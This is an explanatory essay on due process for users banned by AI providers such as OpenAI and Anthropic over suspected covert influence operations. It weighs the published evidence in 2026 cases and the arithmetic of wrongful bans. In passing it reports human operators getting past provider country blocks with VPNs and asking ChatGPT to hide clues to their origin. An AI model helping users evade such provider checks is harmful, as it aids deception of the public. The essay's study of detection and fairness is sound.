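# Due process for people banned by AI providers over suspected coordinated inauthentic behavior

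## Influence operations, AI accounts and what due process means here

An AI provider is a company that runs an AI model people use through an account, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) or Anthropic (Claude). Providers ban accounts, which means closing them rather than warning or suspending the user, when they believe the accounts belong to a covert influence operation, a deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. They also share some of what they learn with other companies and governments. A genuine user mistaken for an operative faces an accusation about who they are, while the company holds the evidence and the suspicion can spread beyond the provider. Due process is the legal term for the safeguards that apply before an accused person is penalized, and it is hard to say how much of it a private company owes such a user.

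### Where "coordinated inauthentic behavior" comes from

The rules that AI providers enforce grew out of social media. Facebook (2018) announced at the end of July that it had removed 32 Pages and accounts for "coordinated inauthentic behavior", saying it did not want people to build sets of accounts "to mislead others about who they are, or what they're doing". One of the Pages, "Resisters", had created an event for a protest against a far-right rally in Washington. Administrators of five legitimate Pages had agreed to co-host it without knowing who was behind it. About 2,600 users had marked themselves as interested, and more than 600 said they would go. Their interest was sincere and the protest was lawful, but Facebook took the event down because its creators were not who they claimed to be.

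The offence was therefore deception about identity, whether or not the posts were true. Gleicher (2019), in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from Russia*, wrote that Facebook acted against accounts "based on their behavior, not the content they post". Under this rule, the company does not have to judge political truth, and it can act against operators who borrow real grievances, as they often do. OpenAI banned two China-linked clusters (sets of accounts it treated as having one operator) in June 2026, and its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described the American argument they had joined as a legitimate debate. The drawback is that a rule about hidden identity affects everyone who hides theirs, including people with good reason to.

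Alex Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, wrote in the July 2018 announcement that enforcing the policy did not depend on confident attribution, the judgment about who runs a cluster of accounts, and Facebook named nobody. Whether a group of accounts is deceptive and whether a particular organization runs it are separate judgments, and a company can be right about one and wrong about the other.

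The term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" was loosely defined from the beginning. By December 2018, Gleicher (2018) was listing under it the removal of 559 Pages and 251 accounts for spam as well as inauthentic behavior, and the banning of 20 Burmese individuals and organizations in a case against military officials. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches online manipulation, called the policy "somewhat cloaked in mystery" in *Hoodwinked* (2020). Facebook's *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) defines the term more narrowly, covering only coordinated campaigns to sway public debate for a strategic goal in which "fake accounts are central to the operation".

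### What an AI provider sees

A social network sees an influence operation's posts, followers and patterns of sharing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that a social media site usually notices an operation once its content is circulating, while Anthropic may see the planning, choice of targets and drafting before anything is published. People also write candidly to chatbots. An operator in Bangladesh who mass-produced invented news stories noted that "no one knows the news is fake". Iranian operators used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to get past Anthropic's block on their country, then named their institutions and roles in conversation. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the people running the Russian accounts OpenAI banned in October 2026 mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their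 superiors.

Anthropic concedes that it cannot see an operation through its own systems once the operation is live, and relies on public reporting, open-source research and data from other companies for the rest. In the Bangladesh case, its investigators found matching videos on three platforms but could not identify the channels that had published the whole output. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) contains a similar admission about how users distribute what its models write. Operators also spread their work across several AI models, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), so any one provider may see only part of an operation.

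On Facebook, the deception is visible on the Page and aimed at its audience, but a ChatGPT account has no audience, so the provider must infer from the prompts that people elsewhere will be misled. That inference can be wrong. A request for thirty short political comments in different voices could be for a network of sockpuppets (fake personas under one person's control), a novel, or a class on propaganda. Outsiders can do little to check the inference, because the conversations are private. When Facebook shared its findings with the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab in 2018, the lab's researchers had public posts to examine. A provider that published a user's conversations would do that user further harm if it had the wrong person.

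Some people who work for an influence operation are also deceived by it. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Russian campaign of October 2026 had hired researchers in Latin America who seem not to have known whom they worked for. Such a person could have real links to an operation without intending to deceive anybody.

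### From first reports to routine bans

OpenAI began public threat reporting in February 2024. Its report of 30 May 2024 covered five operations it had disrupted in three months: two from Russia, one from China, one from Iran and one run by STOIC, a commercial firm in Israel. The operators had used OpenAI's models to write comments and articles, translate, debug code and invent names and biographies for social media accounts. OpenAI rated none of the five above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an operation's content spreads beyond its own accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) describes a ban later that year on accounts that were writing for an Iranian operation known as Storm-2035, including commentary on candidates from both sides of the US presidential election.

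AI providers' reports on malicious use were once occasional but became routine. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives a running total of more than 40 networks by October 2025, including scams and hacking as well as propaganda. OpenAI published further reports in February, June, August and October 2026. Anthropic issued threat reports in March, August and November 2025, and its September 2026 report describes nine influence operations from a period of about nine months. Their operators ranged from state propaganda bodies to an advertising agency in France.

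Nine cases is a tiny number compared with total enforcement. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 for violations of every kind, including breaches of its policy on supported countries. It published the figure as a single total, so the number of people it banned over suspected influence work is unknown. Anthropic also describes the nine as the most notable cases, not typical ones. They are probably the best evidenced too, so they are weak evidence of how sound the less prominent bans are.

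### What the rules forbid, and how sure a provider must be

An earlier Anthropic policy forbade "coordinated inauthentic behavior or disinformation campaigns", using the social media term unchanged. The current *Usage Policy* has a section headed "Do Not Engage in Deceptive Campaigns or Artificial Activity". Users may not "create or operate fake personas, accounts, media outlets, or organizations" to mislead people about where a message comes from, how many people share a view, or whether they are talking to a human. They also may not "intentionally conceal the sponsorship of content or messaging" that is meant to influence the public or officials. The old term still appears in a clause about building tools for such campaigns. A separate section bans disinformation, and there a violation does depend on whether a claim is false or misleading, so Anthropic has only partly kept Facebook's distinction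 between behavior and content.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, do not use the term. They forbid using OpenAI's services to manipulate or deceive people, and their examples include "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" and "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". On its face, the second example covers all campaigning, so a volunteer who openly drafts leaflets for a local candidate could break the rule without misleading anyone.

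The companies also differ over how sure they must be before acting against a user. Anthropic may warn, limit, suspend or cut off a user "if we suspect that you may have violated our Usage Policy", but its transparency page says it may act "if we learn that a user has violated our policies". Suspicion is a much lower standard than knowledge, and these two pages don't make clear which one applies. OpenAI reserves the right to cut off access where it reasonably thinks this is needed to protect its service, its users or other people, so its test depends more on whether the action is necessary than on whether the user broke a rule.

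A banned user first loses access to the tool. Anthropic also forbids banned people to return through a new or existing account, and forbids other customers to give them access, so a colleague who lends a login breaks the rules too. In several of its 2026 cases, Anthropic banned the organization along with the account. An AI ban restricts speech less than removal from Facebook does, because the user keeps an audience and can go on publishing. The harm is more to the user's work, and it could be considerable for a freelance translator or a small newsroom that does its subtitling through one subscription. The user's standing elsewhere may also suffer if the provider has sent identifying details to other companies or the authorities.

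### Five tests for a private decision

The Santa Clara Principles are the best-known attempt to say what due process means for online services. A coalition of organizations, advocates and academics wrote them in May 2018, calling on companies to publish moderation numbers, notify affected users and offer appeals. A broader coalition revised them in 2020 and 2021 after consulting more than 50 organizations and individuals, with the stated aim of "meaningful due process to impacted speakers". Twelve large companies, including Apple, Facebook and Google, have endorsed the text. The principles concern what users post on platforms, so applying them to AI accounts stretches them somewhat, though the revised version does cover account suspensions. Five tests for a ban can be drawn from them.

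1. Notice. The provider tells the user about the ban promptly, in the user's language, and in a form that the user can still open after losing the account.
2. Reasons. The provider identifies the specific rule, and explains how it came to suspect the user: an automated system, a complaint, or a tip. If a government flagged the account, the provider names that government unless the law prevents it.
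3. A chance to answer the evidence. The user can send in further information, and the reviewers must consider it.
4. Review by someone other than the first decider. A person or panel with no part in the original decision looks at the case, knows the language and the cultural context, and gives the user a result with reasons.
5. A remedy that reaches everyone whom the provider told. If the ban was a mistake, restoring the account is half the job. Every company or agency that received the accusation should receive the correction too.

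The test here goes beyond its source on the third and fifth points. On the third, the coalition asked only that users be able to add information. But users cannot rebut a signal, such as a network address or a payment detail that matches someone else's, unless they know about it, so the test requires disclosing enough of the evidence to make a reply possible. The fifth point has the weakest basis in the source. The Principles call on companies to count the accounts they reinstate and to publish information about their part in shared industry databases, but not to correct what other companies have already received. Some duty to do so still seems necessary, because reinstatement at one company does not change the record at another.

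The coalition allowed exceptions to notice, giving spam, phishing and malware as examples. A provider might well argue that propaganda networks belong in the same group, but it would then have to set out that exception in its public rules.

### The contract objection

Lawyers for a provider could answer that courtroom standards do not apply to its bans. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are "a contract between you and Anthropic", and the usage rules form part of it. The user accepted that the company could end access on suspicion. Due process restrains states, which can imprison people and are hard to leave, whereas a banned Claude user can open an account with a competitor. No company can hold hearings for millions of bans, and detailed reasons would show real operators how they were detected. Facebook's experience supports the concern about detailed reasons. Stamos wrote that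 after the company publicly named the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organization behind much of the covert activity around the 2016 US election, it expected the group to change its methods.

The practical worries are serious, but they are objections to holding a trial, which the Principles do not call for. The five tests don't require a judge, cross-examination or proof beyond reasonable doubt. Companies should give priority to appeals against the most severe restrictions, including account suspension, which keeps the burden proportionate. A provider can name the rule and the general kind of evidence without disclosing its detection method. OpenAI already offers an appeal to users who think it has made a mistake, so the disagreement is over how much process to provide rather than whether to provide any.

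The contract argument is weaker than it looks for this kind of ban because it covers only the decision to stop serving a customer. If the provider also tells a competitor or a government that the customer works for a foreign propaganda service, that has consequences the terms of service do not control. The customer may then struggle to go elsewhere, since the next company may have received the warning. For some users, notably in the EU, the law also sets duties beyond the contract. The contract argument is strongest where a provider closes an account, tells nobody else and makes no public accusation. In that case, a short notice and a review by another person may be as much as anyone can reasonably expect.

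## How a provider finds a cluster of accounts and decides who is behind it

How much a provider can explain to a banned user depends on the evidence it has against them, most of which stays private. OpenAI published enough about two investigations in the summer of 2026 for an outsider to follow most of the steps from first lead to ban. The June investigation concerned two China-linked clusters. The August one concerned the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts with an Israeli address, which rejected the accusation.

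### From the first lead to the ban

Providers first screen requests automatically. Developers train a model to refuse requests that would be dangerous from anyone, and classifiers (programs that sort messages into risk categories) flag or block others. These measures do little against propaganda. At a June 2026 forum event that OpenAI (2026) recorded, Ben Nimmo, principal investigator on its Intelligence and Investigations team, compared two imagined users. An ordinary voter asks ChatGPT for a tweet supporting a candidate and posts it under their own name. Someone tied to Chinese law enforcement makes almost the same request and posts the result from a fake account. Only the second is interference, but the model receives very similar requests.

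The harm happens outside the conversation, so investigators have to look for other signs. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that its approach "focuses on patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". High volume can be such a pattern. Nimmo recalled a customer in 2024 who used OpenAI's API, the interface through which other software calls its models, to answer tweets in one invented personality after another, apparently for hundreds of social media accounts. An operation that large is easier to spot, and banning the customer stopped it for about ten weeks. The team also uses AI agents to search for suspicious patterns, and companies share leads. One case in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) began with information from OpenAI. OpenAI did not explain in its June report how it first noticed either Chinese cluster.

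Investigators then decide which other accounts belong with the one they started from. Providers publish very little about this step. Meta says it relied on "behavioral signals, technical indicators, and network analysis" in its own cases. In its June and August reports, OpenAI calls each group of accounts a cluster but doesn't say how many accounts it contained or what linked them. Providers have a reason to withhold more detail, since it might help operators. But the published evidence concerns the group as a whole, so it doesn't show why someone at the edge of a cluster was banned with the rest.

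The provider then compares what the accounts generated with what appeared in public. OpenAI reported that accounts in one of the June clusters asked for comic strips about prices in a power grid operator's capacity auction, using reporting from a real regional newspaper. Investigators found the resulting images and comments on X, on accounts that looked fake. A match like this is strong evidence because it shows what somebody did with the material, so the provider relies less on guessing what the user meant to do.

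After finding a cluster, a provider usually decides who is behind it and then bans the accounts. OpenAI does not allow access from China or Russia, so a person who connects from either country through a VPN breaks its rules even if they never write anything political. OpenAI can therefore be justified under its own rules in closing an account even if it is mistaken about why the person was using the service.

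### The evidence against the two Chinese clusters

The June cluster that OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon" wrote short comments and made images blaming data centers for rising household electricity bills. The one it named "Tech and Tariffs" produced comments and political cartoons against US tariffs and American dominance in technology. Both also targeted Chinese dissidents. The evidence is of several kinds, some much stronger than others.

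| Evidence | An innocent explanation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in Simplified Chinese | The user is one of a billion or so people who write that way | Only in combination |
| Access through a VPN | Nobody in China can use ChatGPT without hiding their location | Only in combination |
| Vocabulary typical of Chinese public security work | A reporter, lawyer or academic who studies policing | Only in combination |
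| Bulk orders for short, colloquial comments | Marketing, teaching, fiction | Only in combination |
| Code to automate logins and manage activity on several platforms | A social media agency | Only in combination |
| Work reports on running covert accounts, which users uploaded or had ChatGPT draft and edit | A journalist translating a leaked document, though this fits editing poorly | Strong alone, against the user who did it |
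| A user describing the accounts they ran as a "water army" | A joke, perhaps | Strong alone, against that user |
| ChatGPT's text and images on X accounts posing as other people | Few, if the match is exact | Strong alone as proof of deception, weak on who ordered it |

The sorting is a judgment, but there is a standard way to reason about it. Evidence is strong to the extent that it would be more probable if the accusation were true than if it were false. Statisticians call the ratio of those two probabilities the likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 percent of Chinese propaganda workers prompt in Simplified Chinese and so do 90 percent of ordinary ChatGPT users in China. The ratio is about 1.06, so the language barely helps an investigator distinguish the two groups. Now suppose that one propaganda worker in five asks ChatGPT to polish a report on running fake personas,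 compared with one ordinary user in ten thousand, which gives a ratio of 2,000.

Ratios from separate pieces of evidence can be multiplied only when the pieces are independent, and several of these are not. Albert Zhang, who investigates Chinese operations for OpenAI, added at the June forum event that the Data Center Bandwagon accounts were active during Beijing business hours. Chinese prompts, a VPN and Beijing hours all follow from the user living in mainland China, so they are not three independent signals.

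That fact matters when combined with the posts on X. Zhang was explaining why the team thought comments from apparent Americans were foreign, and the signals work well for that purpose, because a person typing Chinese while most Americans sleep is unlikely to be the American mother or student whose account posted the text. The combination is good evidence that somebody in China was pretending to be somebody in America, but it does not show who employed them.

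OpenAI concluded that the users behind Data Center Bandwagon were likely a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. It based this partly on work reports they had asked ChatGPT to write and edit, which described how to build credible personas and keep accounts running on platforms that remove fake ones. Such reports are better evidence of what somebody's job is than of how well they do it, since staff exaggerate to their managers. Similarly, in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI relied mainly on what scammers themselves had typed for its account of two scam operations, and it could not independently verify their claims about victims and money.

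OpenAI's evidence on who was behind Tech and Tariffs is weaker. The users asked for risk assessments of public opinion about protests, petitioners, crowd movements in Shanghai and traffic enforcement, which OpenAI thought consistent with people in China's public security system. One user wrote of running a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform, and asked for content that would benefit China. OpenAI also pointed to an instruction that cartoons should show President Trump and never Xi Jinping. That instruction is weaker evidence than it may seem, because anyone living in China has good reason not to draw Xi. OpenAI concluded that the accounts were likely supporting activities "aligned with the interests of the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party), a description that would fit patriotic volunteers as well as police officers.

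### Hedges, and how they wear off

OpenAI's investigators often qualify their conclusions. They say the accounts "likely" originated in China, call the influence operations "apparent" and the X accounts "likely inauthentic", and write that they "could not establish the operators' precise institutional affiliation" for Tech and Tariffs. They also noticed that an X account that had posted one of the Trump cartoons shared images of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, that had earlier circulated on accounts from a Chinese operation OpenAI had named "Nine-emdash Line". They wrote that this was "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection between the two operations".

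It is good practice to publish a link and admit that it falls short, but the same sentence suggests that the overlap reinforces an impression of connected Chinese activity on X. Readers are likely to remember that impression and forget the caveat. The report's headings also drop the word "likely". "Likely originated in China" in the text becomes "PRC-origin network" under each cluster's name and "PRC-linked influence operations" in the title.

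The words have no published scale behind them either. The US intelligence agencies' directive on analytic standards, ICD 203, reserves "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" for 80 to 95 percent. Several people who do this work for AI providers came from neighbouring fields and may have something like those ranges in mind. But OpenAI does not adopt them in either report, so a reader cannot tell whether "likely" means 60 percent or 90 percent. Publishing a scale would take a provider very little effort and would reveal nothing about its methods.

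### What the Breakout Scale grades

The reports do include one number with a defined scale, the Brookings Institution's six-step Breakout Scale, though it is easy to misread. OpenAI put its June findings in Category One, meaning activity on a single platform with no sign of spread beyond the operation's own accounts. Most of the posts it found had little or no engagement. Zhang joked at the forum event that a post's three views were probably from Zhang, Nimmo and the operator checking that the upload had worked.

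The grade helps a provider decide how urgently to act and whether publicity is worthwhile, but it does not show whether a user is guilty or how confident the provider should be in its attribution. A provider could have overwhelming evidence against an operation that nobody noticed and weak evidence about one that reached millions. A low grade does not exonerate the user, who may have been trying hard. When an operation has reached almost nobody, waiting a week to hear from a user whose case is doubtful would do the public very little harm.

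### When the provider is the target

In the Tech and Tariffs case, some of the posts OpenAI investigated were about OpenAI itself. From late 2025, it found a set of X accounts posting variations on the claim that their ChatGPT data had been compromised and that their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI called the allegations "entirely false". None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from its models, so OpenAI had no private records on them and relied on their public behavior.

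OpenAI cited two overlaps between the accounts making the data claim and those in Tech and Tariffs. Accounts in the first set had repeatedly amplified accounts in the second, including by reposting something that a ChatGPT user in the cluster had written about US intelligence agencies hacking mobile networks. On one occasion, accounts from both sets also quoted the same post, by an unrelated verified user, within a few hours of each other. All the accounts quoting that post seemed fake, with few or no followers and creation dates in late 2025, and X appears to have suspended them independently of OpenAI's assessment.

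This is decent evidence that the accounts were fake, but weaker evidence that one organization ran them all, because two customers can get fake accounts from the same supplier. Meta describes the supply chains behind such operations as industrializing, and found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts in Pakistan that somebody had apparently mass-produced for later use. OpenAI also cited as evidence that Chinese networks had attacked foreign rare earth companies in 2022, and that the posts came as Beijing was making AI a priority in its new five-year plan. Those points provide a motive, but they would apply equally to any Chinese operation, including one with no connection to this cluster.

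OpenAI's statement that China-linked operators targeted it depends on two judgments, each only "likely", that Tech and Tariffs came from China and that the accounts making the data claim belonged to the same network. If each judgment had a 75 percent chance of being true and the two were independent, the chance that both were true would be about 56 percent (0.75 × 0.75). The real probabilities could be higher, and the judgments are probably not fully independent. Even so, the report's heading for the cluster describes a network "discrediting OpenAI" without any hedge.

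OpenAI has an interest in who it decides is behind the accounts, because it depends on new data centers and the operations in its report were criticizing data centers and OpenAI. It presented the findings alongside an argument for "democratic AI". At the forum event, one speaker wondered whether Americans who came to oppose AI were "getting a taste of what it's like to live in mainland China". That line of thinking could easily lead to treating critics of the industry as dupes.

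The investigators did not take that step. Zhang stressed that the concerns about data centers were older than the operation and that OpenAI was not attributing them to foreigners. The report also states that the posts had almost no effect, which a company trying to discredit its opponents might have left out. If there is bias, I would expect it to show more in which cases OpenAI publishes and how it describes them than in the evidence. The simplest remedy would be for a provider to ask someone else to review the file whenever it is itself the target. OpenAI does not mention having done so.

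### The Burke Institute and its denial

The June report named no company, so no company could object. The August report, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), named the International Burke Institute, which could. The investigation started with AI-generated social media posts and led to the website of the institute, whose main product is a "sovereignty index" of countries. OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts that it judged "very likely" to have originated in Russia, which is stronger wording than in June.

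Part of the evidence concerns location. The users prompted in Russian, connected through VPNs and told ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues that they were Russian. One of them made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at foreign countries and repeatedly asked for summaries in Russian of the channels' activity. The instruction to remove linguistic clues is the strongest of this evidence, because a native Russian speaker might want idiomatic English for many reasons, but fewer people want to hide where they come from.

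Other evidence shows that the institute was not what it claimed to be. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to experts on the website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong name. An article on migration carried the name and photograph of Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science. A report on Germany referred to "the Svetofor coalition". Germans nicknamed that government the "traffic light" coalition, and "Svetofor" makes sense only as a machine translation of the Russian or another Slavic word for traffic light.

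The institute replied within a day, responding to coverage in the French newspaper *Le Monde*. According to The Jerusalem Post, it "strongly rejects" the portrayal, says it publishes original research and a library of other scholars' work "with full source attribution", and calls its base in Israel a deliberate choice. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the institute's most substantial argument, that third parties who use or cite its work are not in themselves "evidence of cooperation, coordination, funding, or a common underlying purpose".

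This reasoning is sound, because anyone can promote a think tank, including people whose support it doesn't want, and a provider that inferred control from praise would make bad mistakes. But OpenAI's evidence goes beyond praise. Some of the posts that the Russian-speaking users generated appeared on accounts with the institute's name and logo, and the replies they wrote to Substack users came from the institute's own Substack account. An admirer could not have done this, so somebody with access to the institute's accounts was working with these users or was one of them. The institute might conceivably have hired a marketing contractor in good faith without knowing where the contractor's staff were based, but it did not offer that explanation.

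Reporters and researchers then tested the institute's claims about itself, and it came off badly:

- Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University whom the site listed as an expert, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she had no association with it. Other listed experts had died before the institute existed. After OpenAI's report came out, the site changed the name on the migration article to that of one of its real authors.
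- Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, reported that at least three current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, where Brandt works, were on the site and had never heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being a partner. The institute's statement did not deal with that denial, and nobody signed it.
- Šlerka (2026), in *International Burke Institute*, reached Radim Polčák, vice rector of Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, who had "no idea what this is about".

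All of this makes it very hard to believe that the institute is a genuine research body, but it is much weaker evidence of a link to Russia, because a vanity project or a scam could also pad its website with borrowed names. Even the index is ambiguous, since Šlerka notes that it ranks the United States first and Russia fourth. The better support for a Russian link came from Meta, which removed 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts connected with the institute and reported finding links to "actors in Russia". Meta had data that OpenAI did not, such as records of about $6,400 in ad spending, mostly in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. Unlike OpenAI, Meta stated that the operators had created the think tank, but it did not publish its evidence for that conclusion.

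OpenAI found traces suggesting that "a handful of real individuals in Israel may also have represented" the institute in article submissions and at conferences, but it could not determine how they were related to the operators. They might be knowing participants, or people who believed in the institute, like the researchers in Latin America who seem to have worked in good faith for a different Russian operation. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article left out the "may" and reported that OpenAI "said" a handful of people had represented the institute. It also described all 34 copied articles as "misattributed to other authors", although OpenAI had found misattribution only in some. Small errors like these are normal in daily journalism, but the first changes what readers believe about real people whom nobody has accused of anything.

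### How the evidence compares with legal standards

In most civil cases, a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. This standard is called the balance of probabilities or, in the United States, the preponderance of the evidence. A higher American standard, clear and convincing evidence, requires the claim to be highly probable. Many states apply it to fraud, and the US Supreme Court has required at least that much proof before a state can commit someone to a psychiatric hospital indefinitely against their will.

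OpenAI states no standard of proof in its June or August report, but its use of "likely" implies roughly the balance of probabilities, and "very likely" implies something close to clear and convincing evidence. Each claim in the reports should be judged separately, since they do not all reach the same level.

| Claim | Standard the published evidence seems to reach |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT users in both June clusters supplied text to fake accounts on X | Clear and convincing |
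| Data Center Bandwagon worked for provincial governments in China | Balance of probabilities, on documents only OpenAI has read |
| The accounts attacking OpenAI and Tech and Tariffs were one network | Arguably the balance of probabilities |
| Tech and Tariffs and Nine-emdash Line were connected | Neither, as OpenAI accepts |
| Russian-speaking operators wrote for the Burke Institute's own accounts | Clear and convincing |
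| People in Israel knowingly took part | Neither, and OpenAI does not claim it |

These placements are rough, and in one respect they make the provider's findings look stronger than they are. A judge who finds something more likely than not has heard the other side. OpenAI's investigators reached "likely" on their own, using evidence the accused had not seen, so their finding deserves less weight. The placements also apply to groups rather than individual members. Evidence that a cluster worked for a government can be clear and convincing even when the only evidence against one of its members is a shared pattern of use. Neither report gives figures that would help show how often this leads to a wrongful ban.

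It seems reasonable to require more proof as the consequences grow. The balance of probabilities is probably enough to close an account, particularly if the user can appeal. The higher standard is a better fit for publicly naming an organization or giving a person's identity to a government, because reinstatement won't undo the damage. Some real operations would go unnamed for longer under that standard. Judging by these two cases, this drawback might be modest, because OpenAI named no company in June, and its central finding about the institute in August would probably have met the higher standard.

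### What outsiders can check

The Burke case was unusually easy for outsiders to check because the operation had a public website. Anyone could read it, find the original articles and telephone the supposed experts. Quiroz-Gutierrez used an internet archive to establish that the site had published nothing before October 2025. Meta also publishes technical indicators from its cases for other researchers to examine. Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues that AI companies should report on a regular schedule, partly because published findings give journalists and academics leads to follow up, as the Burke case illustrates.

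Still, the journalists confirmed little more than that the institute was a sham. They could not see the prompts, the login records or the reasons for grouping the accounts, so they could not test whether the users were in Russia. Meta could test this to a degree with its own data, but it started from OpenAI's tip, so its finding was not wholly independent. The field is also small. Before joining OpenAI, Nimmo ran global threat intelligence at Meta and helped to found the Digital Forensic Research Lab, the group with which Facebook shared its findings in 2018. Zhang came from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, whose work on the rare earth campaigns OpenAI cited in June. Even without collusion, people who trained together may share assumptions about what a Chinese or Russian operation looks like.

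Outsiders can check less about the June clusters. They can look at the posts that OpenAI reproduced, and X's suspensions support the view that some of the accounts behind them were fake. But the claim about provincial governments depends on work reports that OpenAI has not released, and reporters cannot question the technology company because OpenAI did not name it.

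## How genuine users get banned by mistake

Suppose an AI provider has 100 million accounts, of which 10,000 belong to covert influence operations. (The numbers in this example are illustrative. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the real ones.) The provider's detector catches 90 percent of the covert accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. It produces 9,000 correct flags and about 100,000 wrong ones, because the 0.1 percent applies to 99.99 million accounts. Precision, the share of flagged accounts that are covert, is about 8 percent.

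Now suppose that staff review every flag, uphold 90 percent of the correct ones and clear 95 percent of the genuine users. The provider then bans 8,100 covert accounts and about 5,000 genuine ones. Precision rises to about 62 percent, which means that nearly four in ten banned accounts belong to genuine users.

These mistaken bans happen because the base rate, the share of all accounts that are covert, is only one in 10,000 here. A covert account is 900 times as likely to be flagged as a genuine one (90 percent against 0.1 percent), and a reviewer is 18 times as likely to agree with the flag when the account is covert (90 percent against 5 percent). Together, the flag and the reviewer's agreement multiply the odds that an account is covert by 16,200. But those odds start at 1 to 9,999, so they end at only about 1.6 to 1. For 95 percent of its bans to be right, the provider would need evidence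 about twelve times as strong.

Small changes to the assumptions move the result a long way:

| Change to the example | Covert accounts banned | Genuine accounts banned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,100 | 5,000 | 62% |
| Only 1,000 accounts are covert | 810 | 5,000 | 14% |
| Reviewers clear 50% of innocent users | 8,100 | 50,000 | 14% |
| Reviewers clear 99% of innocent users | 8,100 | 1,000 | 89% |
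| Detector wrongly flags 0.01% | 8,100 | 500 | 94% |

The drop in the third row is probably the most realistic worry. Review adds a lot only if reviewers have information that the detector doesn't use. If they look at the same signals, they will tend to reach the same conclusions, so a 95 percent clearance rate is optimistic.

The example is also unfair to providers because it assumes that they screen everybody. When an investigator starts from a tip, or from text on a known fake account, the accounts under review are much more likely to be fake. The cases that OpenAI publicizes look like targeted investigations of this kind. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives OpenAI's total as 30 covert operations in two and a half years. The arithmetic applies more to automatic bans, and to cases where an investigator who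 has found a few bad accounts searches the whole user base for others like them.

### When honest coordination looks like deception

Volunteers for a cause paste the same message, use the same hashtag and post at the hour the organizer suggested. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) treats coordination, inauthenticity and harm as separate properties. A grassroots campaign can be coordinated and authentic, and someone can run a single fake account without coordinating with anyone. According to the paper, researchers have become good at finding coordination but have had only limited success at telling authentic coordination from inauthentic.

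Vargas, Emami and Traynor ran an early test of this in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020). They compared ten campaigns that Twitter had attributed to states with four genuine communities: members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, academics and security researchers, and a random set of users. For each day, they drew networks connecting accounts that did the same thing, such as tweeting the same text or link within a minute of each other. They trained a classifier on simple statistics of those networks, such as how many accounts each contained and how densely they were connected.

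The classifier scored 0.98 on F1 when tested on new activity from campaigns it had trained on. F1 combines precision with recall (the share of real cases caught) and has a maximum of 1. For campaigns and communities it had never seen, its best score was 0.71. Recall stayed high, at 0.88, but precision was only 0.60, so four in ten alarms were about legitimate communities.

In that test, about one case in four was a real campaign. In a version where only one in ten was real, precision fell to 0.28. The model in that version was also trained on two campaigns instead of five, so the lower base rate doesn't explain the whole drop. Even one in ten is a thousand times the share of covert accounts in the illustrative example.

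Vargas and colleagues then examined the ten days on which the classifier most often misclassified legitimate communities. Three coincided with obvious events: Congress was reacting to the 2019 State of the Union address and, on another day, to the president's declaration of a national emergency, and the UK Parliament was marking Remembrance Sunday. The researchers could find no event behind the other seven, when activity was fairly low. A tenants' association that becomes more active on the day of a rent vote would be harder to clear than members of Congress, whose identities are well known.

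Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) help explain these mistakes in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*. The usual methods return a cluster for any input, including random noise. It is better to test whether two accounts act closer together in time than independent people would, which requires defining what would happen by chance. They tried four definitions on 26 labelled operations. One allows for each account's usual hours, so that two people who are both online at lunchtime don't look suspicious. Another allows for each item's popularity, so that people who all react to a viral post don't look suspicious either.

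The definition of ordinary behavior greatly affected the results. The researchers treated each type of shared action in each operation, such as reposting the same post or using the same hashtag, as a separate data set. Under the most permissive definition, which allows only for the period in which people used that type of action, the theory rated coordination as easy to detect in 84 percent of the data sets. Under the definition that allows for viral items, the figure was 36 percent, and half of the data sets showed no signal of coordination. Part of that drop comes from thin data, since many items had only two accounts sharing them, but an investigator who has not decided what ordinary behavior looks like can still get very different answers.

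They also worked out how much signal a test needs. Each pair of accounts gets a score for how improbable its timing would be by chance, and the average score is zero for independent accounts. Let μ be the average score within a coordinating group of k accounts among n in total. For fairly small groups, no test is reliable unless μ exceeds roughly

√(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1)).

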